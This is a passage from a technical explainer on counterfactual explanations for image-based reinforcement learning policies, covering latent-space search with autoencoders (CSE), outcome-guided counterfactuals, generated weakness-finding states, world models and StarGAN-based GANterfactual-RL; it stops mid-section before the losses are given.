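# Explaining vision-based policies with generative models: GANs, autoencoders and latent-space editing

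## Counterfactual edits and the generative models that make them

A vision-based policy is a neural network trained to take in images and choose an action, such as a direction for a game character or a steering command for a car. Training sets the network's weights, often hundreds of thousands of them or more, and nobody can tell from reading them why the character turned left. One way to explain such a decision is to alter the image slightly until the policy acts differently, then show a person both versions. The altered version usually comes from a generative model, a network that learns to draw images. Researchers have applied this method mostly to agents that play Atari games and to driving models.

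*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man. A pill lies in the top right corner of the maze, but the agent does not take the fastest path to it. It is unclear from this frame alone whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has never learned to recognise the shortest route. In an edited frame that shows the same maze without the ghost, the policy moves right, along the fastest path to the pill. So the agent can find the route, and the ghost caused the detour.

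"Agent" and "policy" refer to the same network, but "agent" is used when thinking of it as a player or driver. A frame is one image. A state is everything the policy receives at one step. For Atari agents, this is usually the current frame stacked with the three before it, because a single frame cannot show which way a ghost or a bullet is moving. For the agents trained in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), a state is four grey frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers, and the network turns it into a probability for each available action.

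A policy chooses action *a* in the query state *s*, the state whose decision someone wants explained. That person picks a target action *a′*. A counterfactual state *s′* is an edited state, as close as possible to *s*, for which the policy chooses *a′*. In an example from Olson and colleagues, an agent playing Space Invaders chooses "move left and shoot", and removing one enemy from the frame changes its action to "move right". The same literature also uses "counterfactual" in other ways. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, keeps the situation fixed and looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome.

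### How an edit differs from a saliency map

The more common way to explain a single decision of an image-based policy is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the frame. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the version that Greydanus and colleagues built for Atari in 2018. This method blurs one small patch of the frame at a time, reruns the policy, and records how much the output changes. The patches that change the output most appear brightest. These maps have exposed faults in agents. One showed that a Ms. Pac-Man agent that kept running into ghosts was not attending to them, and another showed that an agent relied on hint pixels that the researchers had planted in the frame.

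In the Pac-Man detour, a saliency map might well highlight the ghost, but it would not show whether the agent would head for the pill if the ghost were farther away, behind a wall, or absent. A counterfactual state shows one specific change, and anyone can check whether that change alters the agent's action by running the policy on the edited state.

There are also doubts about whether saliency maps are reliable. Olson and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that some techniques gave the same map even after they randomised the network's weights, and Atrey and colleagues (2020), who tested maps of game-playing agents and concluded that they could lead people to wrong inferences. The methods have improved since. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a network called VisionMask to draw a separate map for every action, which partly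 explains why the policy chose one action over another. In the developers' own comparison on Super Mario Bros, VisionMask scored 95.9% on their accuracy measure of faithfulness, and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues scored 16.9%. But even a very good map only marks a region, and the viewer still has to imagine what would have to happen there.

### Why searching over pixels fails

The definition of a counterfactual state is already an optimisation problem:

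$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

Here *π* is the policy and *d* is some measure of distance between two states. The general form comes from Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had automated decisions about people in mind and wrote it for a trained model *f*, an input *x* and a desired output *y′*:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

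The first term shrinks as the output nears the desired one, and the second shrinks as the edited input nears the original. The weight *λ* sets the balance between them. In practice, one solves for *x′*, raises *λ* and solves again until the output is close enough. The procedure uses the same optimisers as ordinary training but adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points because different starts can lead to different solutions, each of which is an explanation in its own right.

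Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactuals on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of what the decision depends on. The same caution applies to games. Huber and colleagues infer that an agent ignores an object if the object stays the same while others frequently change. That may be a fair conclusion from many edits, but a single edit cannot support it.

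The method works well with three inputs, but with the thousands of pixels in an image it finds faint noise instead of a missing ghost. Suppose a frame has 6,400 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and erasing a ghost changes 64 of them by 0.5 each. The sum of squared changes is 16. Changing every pixel in the frame by 0.01, which a viewer would hardly see, gives a sum of only 0.64. If some pattern of such tiny changes also flips the action, a search that minimises squared distance will choose it over erasing the ghost, because its sum is 25 times smaller. Summing absolute changes instead, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, reverses the order in this example (64 for the noise, 32 for the ghost), but noise half as strong would tie with the ghost, and anything fainter would again have the smaller sum.

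For years it has been easy to find adversarial perturbations for image classifiers, which are barely visible changes to an image that make a network assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", since both are the smallest change that alters the output. They say informally that the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images. Such an edit is useless as an explanation because it satisfies the formula for a counterfactual without telling a person anything about recognizable objects, such as the ghosts in a game. They concluded in 2017 that reliable counterfactuals for images would need a better description of what real images are.

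The Contrastive Explanation Method of Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, was an early attempt to supply one. It looks for a "pertinent negative", a small addition to an image that would change its class. In their example a network reads a handwritten digit as a 3, and the method finds a short horizontal stroke at the top that would turn the reading into a 5. So the digit is a 3 partly because that stroke is absent. To find the addition *δ* to an image *x₀*, the method minimises

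$$c\,f(\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The function *f* stays high while the original class still has the top score. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on real images, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image is unrealistic. This term is optional, and Dhurandhar and colleagues ran the digit test with and without it.

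Olson and colleagues tried the method on Atari frames, treating each pixel as a feature and each pertinent negative as a counterfactual state. After an extensive search over the method's settings, they got only frames identical to the query frame or frames speckled with what they call "snow". They judged the output too poor to use even as a baseline in their user study. This is a single trial by researchers proposing a rival method, but there are reasons to expect the result. A pertinent negative can only add to the image, so it could never remove an enemy, which is the change in the Space Invaders example. The autoencoder only penalises bad edits, and the search still changes the image pixel by pixel.

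### Networks that draw the edit

The alternative is to search among images that a network has learned to generate. The simplest such network is the autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a short vector of numbers, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. Training compares the rebuilt image with the original and adjusts both parts to reduce the difference. In a game that shows only a white ball on a black field, each frame has thousands of pixels, but only the ball's horizontal and vertical positions vary, so a vector of two numbers is enough for the decoder to rebuild the frame. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Changing one number in a vector and decoding the result should move the ball, which is an edit a person can understand, whereas changing one pixel in the frame only makes a speck.

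Vectors that lie between those of real frames may not decode to realistic images, because training only requires the vectors of real frames to decode correctly. The encoder might place frames with the ball on the left in one cluster and frames with the ball on the right in another, far away. A vector halfway between the clusters is then unlike any the decoder was trained on, and the output may be a smear or two half-bright balls. Researchers call gaps like this "holes", and Olson and colleagues say they are why moving through a plain autoencoder's latent space often produces unrealistic pictures. A search that enters a hole has the same problem as the pixel search, since it finds an image that changes the policy's action but could not occur in the game.

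Both of the usual remedies add a training penalty that pushes the vectors towards a chosen distribution, typically a bell curve centred on zero, so that they fill the space without gaps. In the variational autoencoder of Kingma and Welling (2013), the encoder maps each frame to a small cloud, described by a centre and a spread, and the decoder must rebuild the frame from a point drawn at random from that cloud. As the penalty pulls every cloud towards the bell curve, clouds for neighbouring ball positions come to overlap, and a vector between two of them decodes to a ball in between. The decoded frames are somewhat blurred, because where clouds overlap the decoder outputs a compromise between several frames.

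The Wasserstein autoencoder (Tolstikhin and colleagues, 2018) applies the penalty to the pooled vectors of all frames rather than to each frame's cloud. In the ball game, each position can keep one exact vector, as long as the vectors together match the chosen distribution. One can measure the mismatch by comparing the encoded frames with a random sample from that distribution, based on how similar the points are within each set and across the two. Olson and colleagues use this kind of autoencoder, but they apply it to the policy's internal vector for a state rather than to the frame.

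Neither penalty stops small objects from vanishing from the decoder's output, which matters a good deal in games. The training error adds up over all pixels, and nearly all the pixels in an Atari frame are background, so a decoder that draws the background perfectly but leaves out a bullet has a very small error. Yet the bullet may be the whole reason the agent moved. Olson and colleagues had to change their training error to keep the bullets in Space Invaders from disappearing.

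A generative adversarial network, or GAN, gets its standard of realism from a second network in place of a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The generator *G* turns a random vector *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* receives an image and outputs the probability that it is real and not drawn by the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) trained the two against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

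The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this quantity, and the generator adjusts its own to lower it. If an early generator produces Pac-Man frames with a ghost halfway inside a wall, the discriminator can learn to treat this as a sign that a frame is generated, and the generator can then improve only by keeping ghosts in the corridors. Blur also helps the discriminator identify generated frames, so GAN images tend to be sharper than those of a variational autoencoder.

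A plain GAN generates images from random vectors, but an explanation has to start from the frame on which the policy acted. One solution, used by Huber and colleagues, is to give the generator this query frame and a target action, and train it to translate the frame into one suited to that action, much as image-translation networks turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Another is to take a pretrained generator, find the vector that makes it reproduce the query frame, and edit that vector. In both cases, adversarial training only pushes the generator to make realistic images. It does not involve the policy, so a method needs something else to ensure that the edited image changes the policy's action.

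Diffusion models, the newest of these families, learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to estimate the added noise. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new image. To edit a Pac-Man frame, one can add noise only part of the way, so that the outline of the maze remains while the network redraws the ghosts and pills.

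### What is different about policies

Most of these tools were developed for image classifiers, and they need little change to run on a policy, because a policy also takes an image and picks one option from a list. However, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition of a counterfactual cannot be carried over unchanged.

A generator that explains a classifier can learn from the classifier's labelled training images how the classes differ. An agent trained by trial and error in a game has no such dataset, so researchers run the trained agent, save the frames, and label each one with the action the agent chose. These labels record what the policy does, good or bad, which is what an explanation needs. But the dataset is imbalanced, because the agent favours certain actions and keeps returning to the same situations. There is also no ground truth to check the edits against. The designer specifies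 a reward, and the agent may earn it with a strategy that a person would not expect, so a viewer cannot judge an edit by whether the policy's reasons look sensible.

The number of actions also matters. A rejected loan applicant has one alternative in mind, but Space Invaders has six actions, so every query state has five possible targets and at least as many counterfactual states, and somebody must decide which to show. Some targets are uninformative because the action has no effect. Ms. Pac-Man ignores a move into a wall, for example, so an edit that makes the policy choose that move explains very little. For their user study, Huber and colleagues allowed only targets that would change the character's course, such as turning round in a corridor. Zuo and colleagues note that a good classifier usually gives the rejected classes probabilities close to zero, while a policy may rate a rejected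 action only slightly below the chosen one. When two actions are nearly tied, a trivial edit can change which one the policy chooses, so the edit explains little.

Stacked frames cause a more technical problem. Huber and colleagues train their generator on single colour frames, because those are what a human player sees, and keep only the newest of the four frames in each state. To test an edited frame, they copy it four times and pass the stack to the policy, arguing that the newest frame generally influences the decision most. But copying removes any motion that was present in the query state, so if the action changes, the cause may be the edit, the missing motion, or both. One control would be to stack four copies of the unedited frame and check that the policy still chooses its original action.

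Finally, an edit to the current picture cannot depict the plan an action belongs to. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. If the agent moves right, the natural explanation is that it picked up the blue key some steps ago and the blue lock lies to the right. An edit can show only that the agent would go elsewhere if the lock were elsewhere. How serious this limit is depends on what one wants explained. The Atari policy of Olson and colleagues has no memory beyond its four input frames, so whatever makes it act at a given step must be in those frames or in its fixed weights, and an edit can in principle isolate the part that lies in the frames. It would not show what the action is for, and Olson and colleagues say that they do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

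These complications may be part of why the field is small. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and finds five that explain an action through a counterfactual state, compared with 32 that use saliency maps. Three of the five, by Olson and colleagues, Huber and colleagues, and Samadi and colleagues (2024), generate the state with a GAN. Of the other two, one applies changes from a predefined list and the other looks for a sequence of actions that would lead to the counterfactual state. The survey covers agents that learn from reward, so its count would exclude a driving model that learned by copying human drivers.

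In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) remark that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. They use a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, where the state is a list of 38 numbers instead of an image. They adapted the GAN of Huber and colleagues to such lists and checked its edits against three simple rules, for example that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for. The GAN had learned what a state usually looks like from half a million recorded examples, but only 82% of its edits obeyed the rules. Three methods that search only through states the simulator can reach scored 100%.

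## Searching an autoencoder's latent space for the edit

Olson and colleagues built counterfactual state explanations (CSE) for Atari agents. A set of networks first learns from recorded play to redraw a game state from the policy's action probabilities and a short description of the scene. To explain a decision, CSE keeps the description, shifts the probabilities towards the target action, and draws the state again. The difference between the two pictures is the explanation. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) presented a first version, which the 2021 paper refined.

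### Separating the scene from the action

CSE splits the policy network in two near its end. The larger part, *A*, turns a state *s* into a vector *z*, which has 256 numbers in the 2019 version. The remaining part, which Olson and colleagues call *π*, is typically a single layer that turns *z* into one probability per action. The whole policy is then *π(A(s))*, so the state affects the action only through *z*.

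Next to the policy sits an autoencoder. Its encoder *E* compresses the state to 16 numbers in the 2019 version. Its decoder, which the papers call the generator *G*, receives those numbers together with the action probabilities and has to redraw the state. Training over the set *X* of recorded states reduces the squared error:

$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \big\|G\big(E(s), \pi(A(s))\big) - s\big\|_2^2$$

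With this loss alone, changing the probabilities would do little or nothing to the picture. The policy computes them from *s*, so *E(s)* could also hold any information they contain. If the 16 numbers already encode that an enemy is above the ship, *G* can draw the enemy from them and ignore the probabilities, and its error will be just as low. Replacing "shoot" with "move right" would then produce the same frame.

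Olson and colleagues therefore strip from *E(s)* whatever reveals the action, with a technique they take from Lample and colleagues (2017). A third network, the discriminator *D*, receives *E(s)* and learns to predict the action probabilities. Unlike the discriminator of an ordinary GAN, it never sees a picture and does not judge realism. Its loss is

$$L_D = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \big\|D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s))\big\|_2^2$$

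The encoder trains against it, and tries to make the discriminator's prediction as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy *H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*, so the encoder minimises

$$L_{Adv} = \frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} -H\big(D(E(s))\big)$$

Space Invaders has six actions, so the entropy is highest, at about 1.79, when *D* gives each a probability of one sixth. Suppose the agent shoots whenever an enemy is overhead. As long as *E(s)* records that enemy, *D* can predict "shoot" with confidence and the encoder's loss stays high. Once the encoder drops the enemy, *G* can restore it only by using the high probability of "shoot". If "move right" then becomes the most probable action, *G* draws whatever usually accompanies moving right. Raising the weight *λ*, which is 20 in the 2019 version, makes the encoder remove more information about the action but makes the pictures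 somewhat worse.

Six action probabilities don't determine where every enemy stood, so *G* fills in what was typical in the recorded play. It learns an association between pictures and action probabilities. None of the three losses involves running the policy on a redrawn state to check how it would act.

To keep bullets from vanishing, the 2021 version clips the reconstruction loss from below at 0.0001, so any smaller squared error counts as 0.0001. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this means that improving a pixel that is already off by less than 0.01 no longer lowers the loss, and training focuses on larger errors, such as the pixels of a missing bullet.

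The agent generates the training data by playing 25 million steps (40 million in 2019). It takes a random action in one step out of five, which brings it into situations that its own choices would rarely produce. Each state is labeled with the policy's action probabilities, so the random moves do not corrupt the labels.

### Moving towards the target action

Olson and colleagues look for a vector close to the internal vector *z* that leads to the target action, so that the edit is based on probabilities the policy could have produced. Setting the target action's probability to 1 and the others to 0 would be simpler, but the policy seldom produces such probabilities. *G* has had little training on them, and the frame it draws may be unrealistic.

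The Wasserstein autoencoder is meant to keep this search out of holes in the latent space. Its encoder *E_w* maps *z* to a smaller vector *z_w*, which has 128 numbers in the 2019 version, and its decoder *D_w* maps *z_w* back. In the 2021 version, the encoder also scales every *z_w* to length 1, so they all lie on the surface of a sphere.

The search starts at *E_w(A(s))*, the point that belongs to the query state. Ideally it would find the closest point for which the target action *a′* has the highest probability. That is a constrained problem, and Olson and colleagues replace it with one that ordinary gradient descent can handle:

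$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \; \big\|z_w - E_w(A(s))\big\|_2^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big)$$

The squared distance keeps the point near its start, and the logarithm falls as the target action becomes more probable. After the search, *D_w* turns the final point into a vector *z*, the policy's last layers turn *z* into action probabilities, and *G* combines these with the unchanged *E(s)* to generate the counterfactual state.

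Some of the 2019 results are easy to interpret. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the edit adds an enemy on the left when the target action is to turn the submarine around while firing. In Crazy Climber, the agent climbs straight up once an enemy above it is gone. But another Seaquest edit shows two submarines, which never happens in the game.

Olson and colleagues also tried a version without the encoder, the discriminator or the Wasserstein autoencoder. In this version, *G* learned to reconstruct the state from *z* alone, and the search followed the gradient in *z* directly. The states it produced were not fully realistic. This result supports the full method, but it doesn't show which of the three networks matters most, because the experiment removed all three at once.

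### How far the search goes

The relaxed objective does not have the same solution as the constrained problem it replaces. An invented example, which does not come from the CSE papers, makes the difference visible. Take a policy with two actions and a latent space of a single number *z*. The query state is at *z* = 0, and the probability of the target action is *p* = sigmoid(4*z* − 2), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The action changes at *z* = 0.5, where *p* passes one half, so the smallest edit that works has length 0.5. The objective is *z*² + log(1 − *p*):

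| *z* | *p* | *z*² | log(1 − *p*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | −2.13 | −1.13 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 4 | −6.00 | −2.00 |
| 3 | 0.99995 | 9 | −10.00 | −1.00 |

The sum keeps falling well after the action has changed and reaches its minimum at about *z* = 1.995. The slope is negative everywhere between zero and the minimum, so gradient descent from zero ends four times as far from the query state as it needs to go to change the action.

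This happens because log(1 − *p*) has no lower limit. Once the policy strongly favours the target action, each unit of *z* lowers the logarithm by about 4, while the distance term rises by 2*z* per unit, and the two balance near *z* = 2. The more common loss for this purpose, −log *p*, levels off at zero, so in the same example the search would stop at about *z* = 0.67, with *p* at 66%.

Weighting the distance term does not solve the problem either. Multiplying *z*² by 1.5 moves the minimum to about 1.28, which is still too far. Multiplying it by 4 leaves the search stuck at 0.08, where the policy still chooses its original action. The right weight depends on how steeply the probabilities change around the query state, so other methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, adjust the balance during the search. The open-source library Alibi changes the weight on the distance when the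 search has found counterfactuals, or failed to find any, for many steps in a row. The CSE objective has no weight on either term.

Whether CSE overshoots depends on when its search stops, and Olson and colleagues do not give a stopping rule, step size or number of steps. If the search stops as soon as the action changes, the shape of the loss hardly matters. Huber and colleagues timed CSE on two Space Invaders agents and measured an average of 0.02 seconds per edit for one and 6.18 seconds for the other, with a standard deviation of 9.73 seconds for the second. A fixed number of steps should take roughly the same time for every state, so the search probably stops when some condition is met. The timings are not enough to tell whether that condition is a change of action or a loss that has stopped falling.

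If it is the loss, scaling *z_w* to length 1 would give little protection. Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so the squared distance cannot exceed 4 while the search stays on the sphere. The logarithm drops below −4 once the target action has a probability of about 98%, so a policy that can become that certain could pull the search to the far side of the sphere. The action vector passed to *G* would then have almost all the probability on one action, which is nearly the vector that Olson and colleagues set out to avoid.

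Overshooting makes CSE's edits larger than necessary without the benefit it should bring, a more secure change of action. The search guarantees, at most, that the policy's last layers prefer the target action for the vector *D_w(z_w\*)*. But the viewer sees the picture that *G* draws afterwards, which the policy has to process from its first layer on. When Huber and colleagues fed CSE's pictures back to five agents, the agents chose the target action for only 17% to 28% of them. They attribute this partly to the generator's loss, which does not require the finished frame to produce the action.

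### Stopping at the first change

Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also search a latent space, but they stop as soon as the edit meets its goal. Their goal is to change an outcome variable, a number that describes the agent's situation, rather than to produce a particular action. One such variable is riskiness, the gap between the best and worst outcomes the agent expects from its available actions. In their motivating example, someone wants to know what a self-driving car treats as risky. If adding jaywalkers to the street raises riskiness, the car has recognised the danger. The other two variables are value, the agent's estimate of its future reward, and confidence, which is high when the agent's action probabilities are concentrated on a few actions.

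They train one variational autoencoder to reconstruct the agent's observation from a latent vector *z*, and small additional networks predict the outcome variables from the same vector. This should arrange the latent space so that moving through it changes outcomes as well as appearances. CSE does nearly the reverse, since it removes information about the action from the vector that describes the scene.

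Yeh and colleagues propose two ways to move. Gradient steps follow the predictor of the chosen variable up or down:

$$z \leftarrow z \pm \lambda_1 \nabla_z\, y(z)$$

Here *y* is the predicted outcome. After each step they apply what they call a plausibility adjustment, in which they decode *z* into an observation, encode and decode that again, and nudge *z* to make the two decoded observations more alike. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied the same test of realism to images. The loop ends when the outcome has changed enough, or after 1,000 steps. There is no distance term, so the result stays close to the query state only because the search starts there and stops early.

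Interpolation starts from a real recorded case. From the training data the method takes the observation most similar to the query whose outcome already meets the goal, known as the nearest unlike neighbour. It then moves in a straight line between the two encodings,

$$z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, z_{query} + \alpha\, z_{neighbour}$$

and keeps the first value of *α* at which the outcome changes. If *α* reaches 1, the attempt counts as a failure, because the result is only the stored case.

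The tests used three environments, none of which gives the agent camera-like images. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and observes four numbers. Canniballs is a grid game in which a ball eats weaker creatures and avoids stronger ones. In a custom StarCraft II mission, the agent receives a stack of map layers showing units, buildings and terrain. This mission is a partial exception to Gajcin and colleagues' remark that counterfactuals for such agents have been limited to grid worlds and Atari. For each environment, Yeh and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes and posed 600 queries, 100 for each combination of three variables and two directions of change. For riskiness and confidence, which run from −1 to 1, the edit had to shift the variable by 0.5.

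| Environment | Method | Difference from query | Anomaly score | Share that met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canniballs | Stored case | 1,754.9 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Interpolation | 5.5 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Gradient steps | 18.9 | 12.6 | 99% |
| StarCraft II | Stored case | 1,746.1 | 7.5 | 100% |
| StarCraft II | Interpolation | 1,234.9 | 30.4 | 67% |
| StarCraft II | Gradient steps | 83.4 | 33.7 | 97% |

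The difference measures how much of the observation changed, and the anomaly score is the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the edited observation. Lower is better for both. Gradient steps succeed on nearly every query, and their edits are far closer to the original observation than stored cases are. Yeh and colleagues describe the anomaly scores of the generated edits as within the range of the stored cases, but in StarCraft the average score for gradient steps is more than four times that of the stored cases.

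A more concrete test supports the joint training. Yeh and colleagues labelled several thousand StarCraft scenes as normal or anomalous, for instance because a unit was half drawn or a unique building appeared twice, and set a threshold that classified 95% of the held-out scenes correctly. Gradient steps produced 46 anomalous edits in the jointly trained latent space and 107 in one trained only to rebuild observations, with the predictors added afterwards. The share of gradient edits that met the goal also fell, from 97% to 81%. For interpolation, anomalies rose from 4 to 69. The plausibility adjustment reduced the anomalies from interpolation from 20 to 4, but those from gradient steps only from 48 to 46.

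The high success rates are judged by the autoencoder's own predictor, the same network whose gradient guides the search, and the edited observation does not go back to the agent. Yeh and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.1 for these predictions on test data, which allows a typical error of up to about 0.3, a large error next to a required change of 0.5. The error may well be larger on edited states, since a search that follows a predictor's gradient also tends to find inputs where the predictor is wrong. So the 97% for StarCraft and the 17% to 28% for CSE measure different things, because only CSE's figures come from the policy's own output. Yeh and colleagues also left it to later work to test whether people learn anything from the edits.

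### Generating a situation from scratch

Instead of starting from a query state, one can search the latent space for any state that makes the agent behave in a chosen way. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) did this for 50 Atari games and a driving simulator in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first tried to optimise the pixels directly, starting from noise and using the usual techniques for keeping such images natural. The resulting images activated the network but looked nothing like the game, much like those Olson and colleagues got when they searched over pixels.

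Their generator is a variational autoencoder with two changes. The first concerns small objects. Where CSE puts a floor under the error, Rupprecht and colleagues multiply each pixel's error by the policy's sensitivity to that pixel, so that the ball in Pong counts for more than the background. The second change is a loss that compares the policy's output on the real state with its output on the redrawn one:

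$$L_a(s) = \big\|A(s) - A(\hat{s})\big\|_2^2$$

Here *A* is the agent's whole output, for example its estimate of future reward for each action, and *ŝ* is the redrawn state. This links the finished picture to the policy, a link that CSE's generator lacks.

They tested the generator by letting the agent play while it saw only redrawn frames, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In Pong the agent normally scores 14. It scored −8 when a plain variational autoencoder redrew the frames, presumably because the ball was missing. It scored 4 with the pixel weighting alone and 14 again with both changes. But in Q\*bert the score fell from 64 to 31 even with both changes, so the redrawn frames still lacked something the agent used. The test is easy to run and would suit any of the methods in this section.

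To find a state of interest, Rupprecht and colleagues start from a random point *x* in the latent space and minimise

$$T\big(\pi(g(x))\big) + \alpha\, R(x)$$

The decoder *g* generates the state, and the target function *T* specifies what the user is looking for. This can be a state in which the agent rates braking highly, expects little reward even from its best action, or rates its best and worst actions very differently. The term *R* keeps *x* near the normal distribution on which the decoder was trained.

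The results are not minimal edits, because the formula contains no particular state *s* to stay close to. CSE penalises distance from the query state, but *R* only penalises distance from what is typical. A generated street on which the car brakes may differ from any other street in its buildings, traffic and lights, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture which of these made the car brake. The method is suited to finding what kinds of situation make the agent brake, which requires looking at what many samples have in common.

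In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states that maximise the value of each action. A submarine must surface when its oxygen is low, so low oxygen should appear mostly in the states generated for "up". It appeared in the states for every action, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly of suffocation rather than in collisions. They admit that the recorded frames contained the same evidence, but argue that a handful of generated samples is easier to review than 10,000 frames.

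In the driving test, an agent learned to drive among pedestrians who crossed carefully. Rupprecht and colleagues then used the generator to produce situations in which the agent expected little reward. The images showed cars, intersections and traffic lights, but no imminent collision with a person, and the researchers concluded that the agent had not grasped the danger. The missing collisions are weak evidence on their own, because the generator might have been unable to produce one. It had trained on recordings in which people hardly ever stepped in front of the car, and its pixel weighting gives little importance to objects that the policy ignores. The follow-up test gave stronger evidence, because the agent ran over pedestrians when it was moved to a version of the simulator where they were distracted.

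Rupprecht and colleagues also checked that the generator was not replaying its training data. They compared each generated sample with the closest recorded frame and found that 73% differed in more than a fifth of their pixels. This shows that the states are new, but they could still be impossible, since a street with a floating car would also be far from every recorded frame.

### World models and hand-made edits

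Gradient search in a latent space is still used for image classifiers. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents a version designed to work with newer generative models as they appear. Recent work on agents has turned to world models, networks that predict how the environment will change after an action. A world model encodes each frame in a latent space and can often decode it back into an image, so an agent that has one already has most of what CSE must train separately.

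*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) addresses a question close to the one CSE answers. The user names an action that the agent did not take, and the method generates an image meant to show how the world should have looked for the agent to choose it. It does this by adding a reverse model to DreamerV3, an agent that learns through a world model. Given a later state and the action that led there, the reverse model predicts the latent code of the earlier state and decodes it into an image. Training compares this image with the actual previous frame, so the model learns which situations tend to precede an action. As with CSE's generator, this does not establish whether the agent would take the requested action if it received the image.

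Most other work on world models uses "counterfactual" to mean a changed action and its consequences, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) instead edits a latent state. It changes the 192-number hidden state of a small world model of two colliding objects along only four directions, and the model then continues along the altered course. The experiment is about what the world model has stored and does not explain a policy.

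When the state is a list of objects instead of an image, a researcher can edit it by hand, without a generative model. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) change one element of the state in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and read the agent's value function, its estimate of the reward still to come. A diamond is useful only to a player who carries an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the states they tested, the value was higher with both present than with only one or neither. Because the edited state contains exactly what the researcher put there, there is no risk that a blurred diamond misled the network. The method requires an environment that provides such a list, which an Atari screen or a camera on a car does not.

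## Training a GAN to translate frames from one action to another

No loss in CSE ties the finished picture to the policy's choice, and its edits seldom produce the target action. GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, uses one generator that receives a frame and a target action and draws the edited frame in a single step. The task becomes image translation between actions instead of between horses and zebras. All the states for which the agent chooses the same action form one domain:

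$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

The Pac-Man agents have five actions, so there are five domains. The "left" domain holds every state in which the agent went left. Ghosts and pills vary widely within a domain, so the generator has to learn what its frames have in common that the frames of another domain lack. Translating a frame from "left" to "right" should then change whatever made the agent go left and keep the rest.

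Early translation networks needed a separate generator for each direction between two domains. With one domain per action, that would mean 20 generators for five actions and 30 for the six actions of Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues therefore build on StarGAN (Choi et al., 2018), which has a single generator that takes the target domain as an extra input.

### What the generator learns from

StarGAN's discriminator has two outputs for each frame. One, *D_src*, is a score for how real the frame looks. The other, *D_cls*, gives a probability for each action. The score enters the adversarial loss:

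$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_s[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat s} D_{src}(\hat s)\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

As in the original GAN, the discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit, so the discriminator could widen the gap by scaling up all its scores. The last term prevents this by penalising the discriminator when the slope of its score at *ŝ*, a random blend of a real frame and a generated one, differs from 1.

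The action probabilities enter two further losses:

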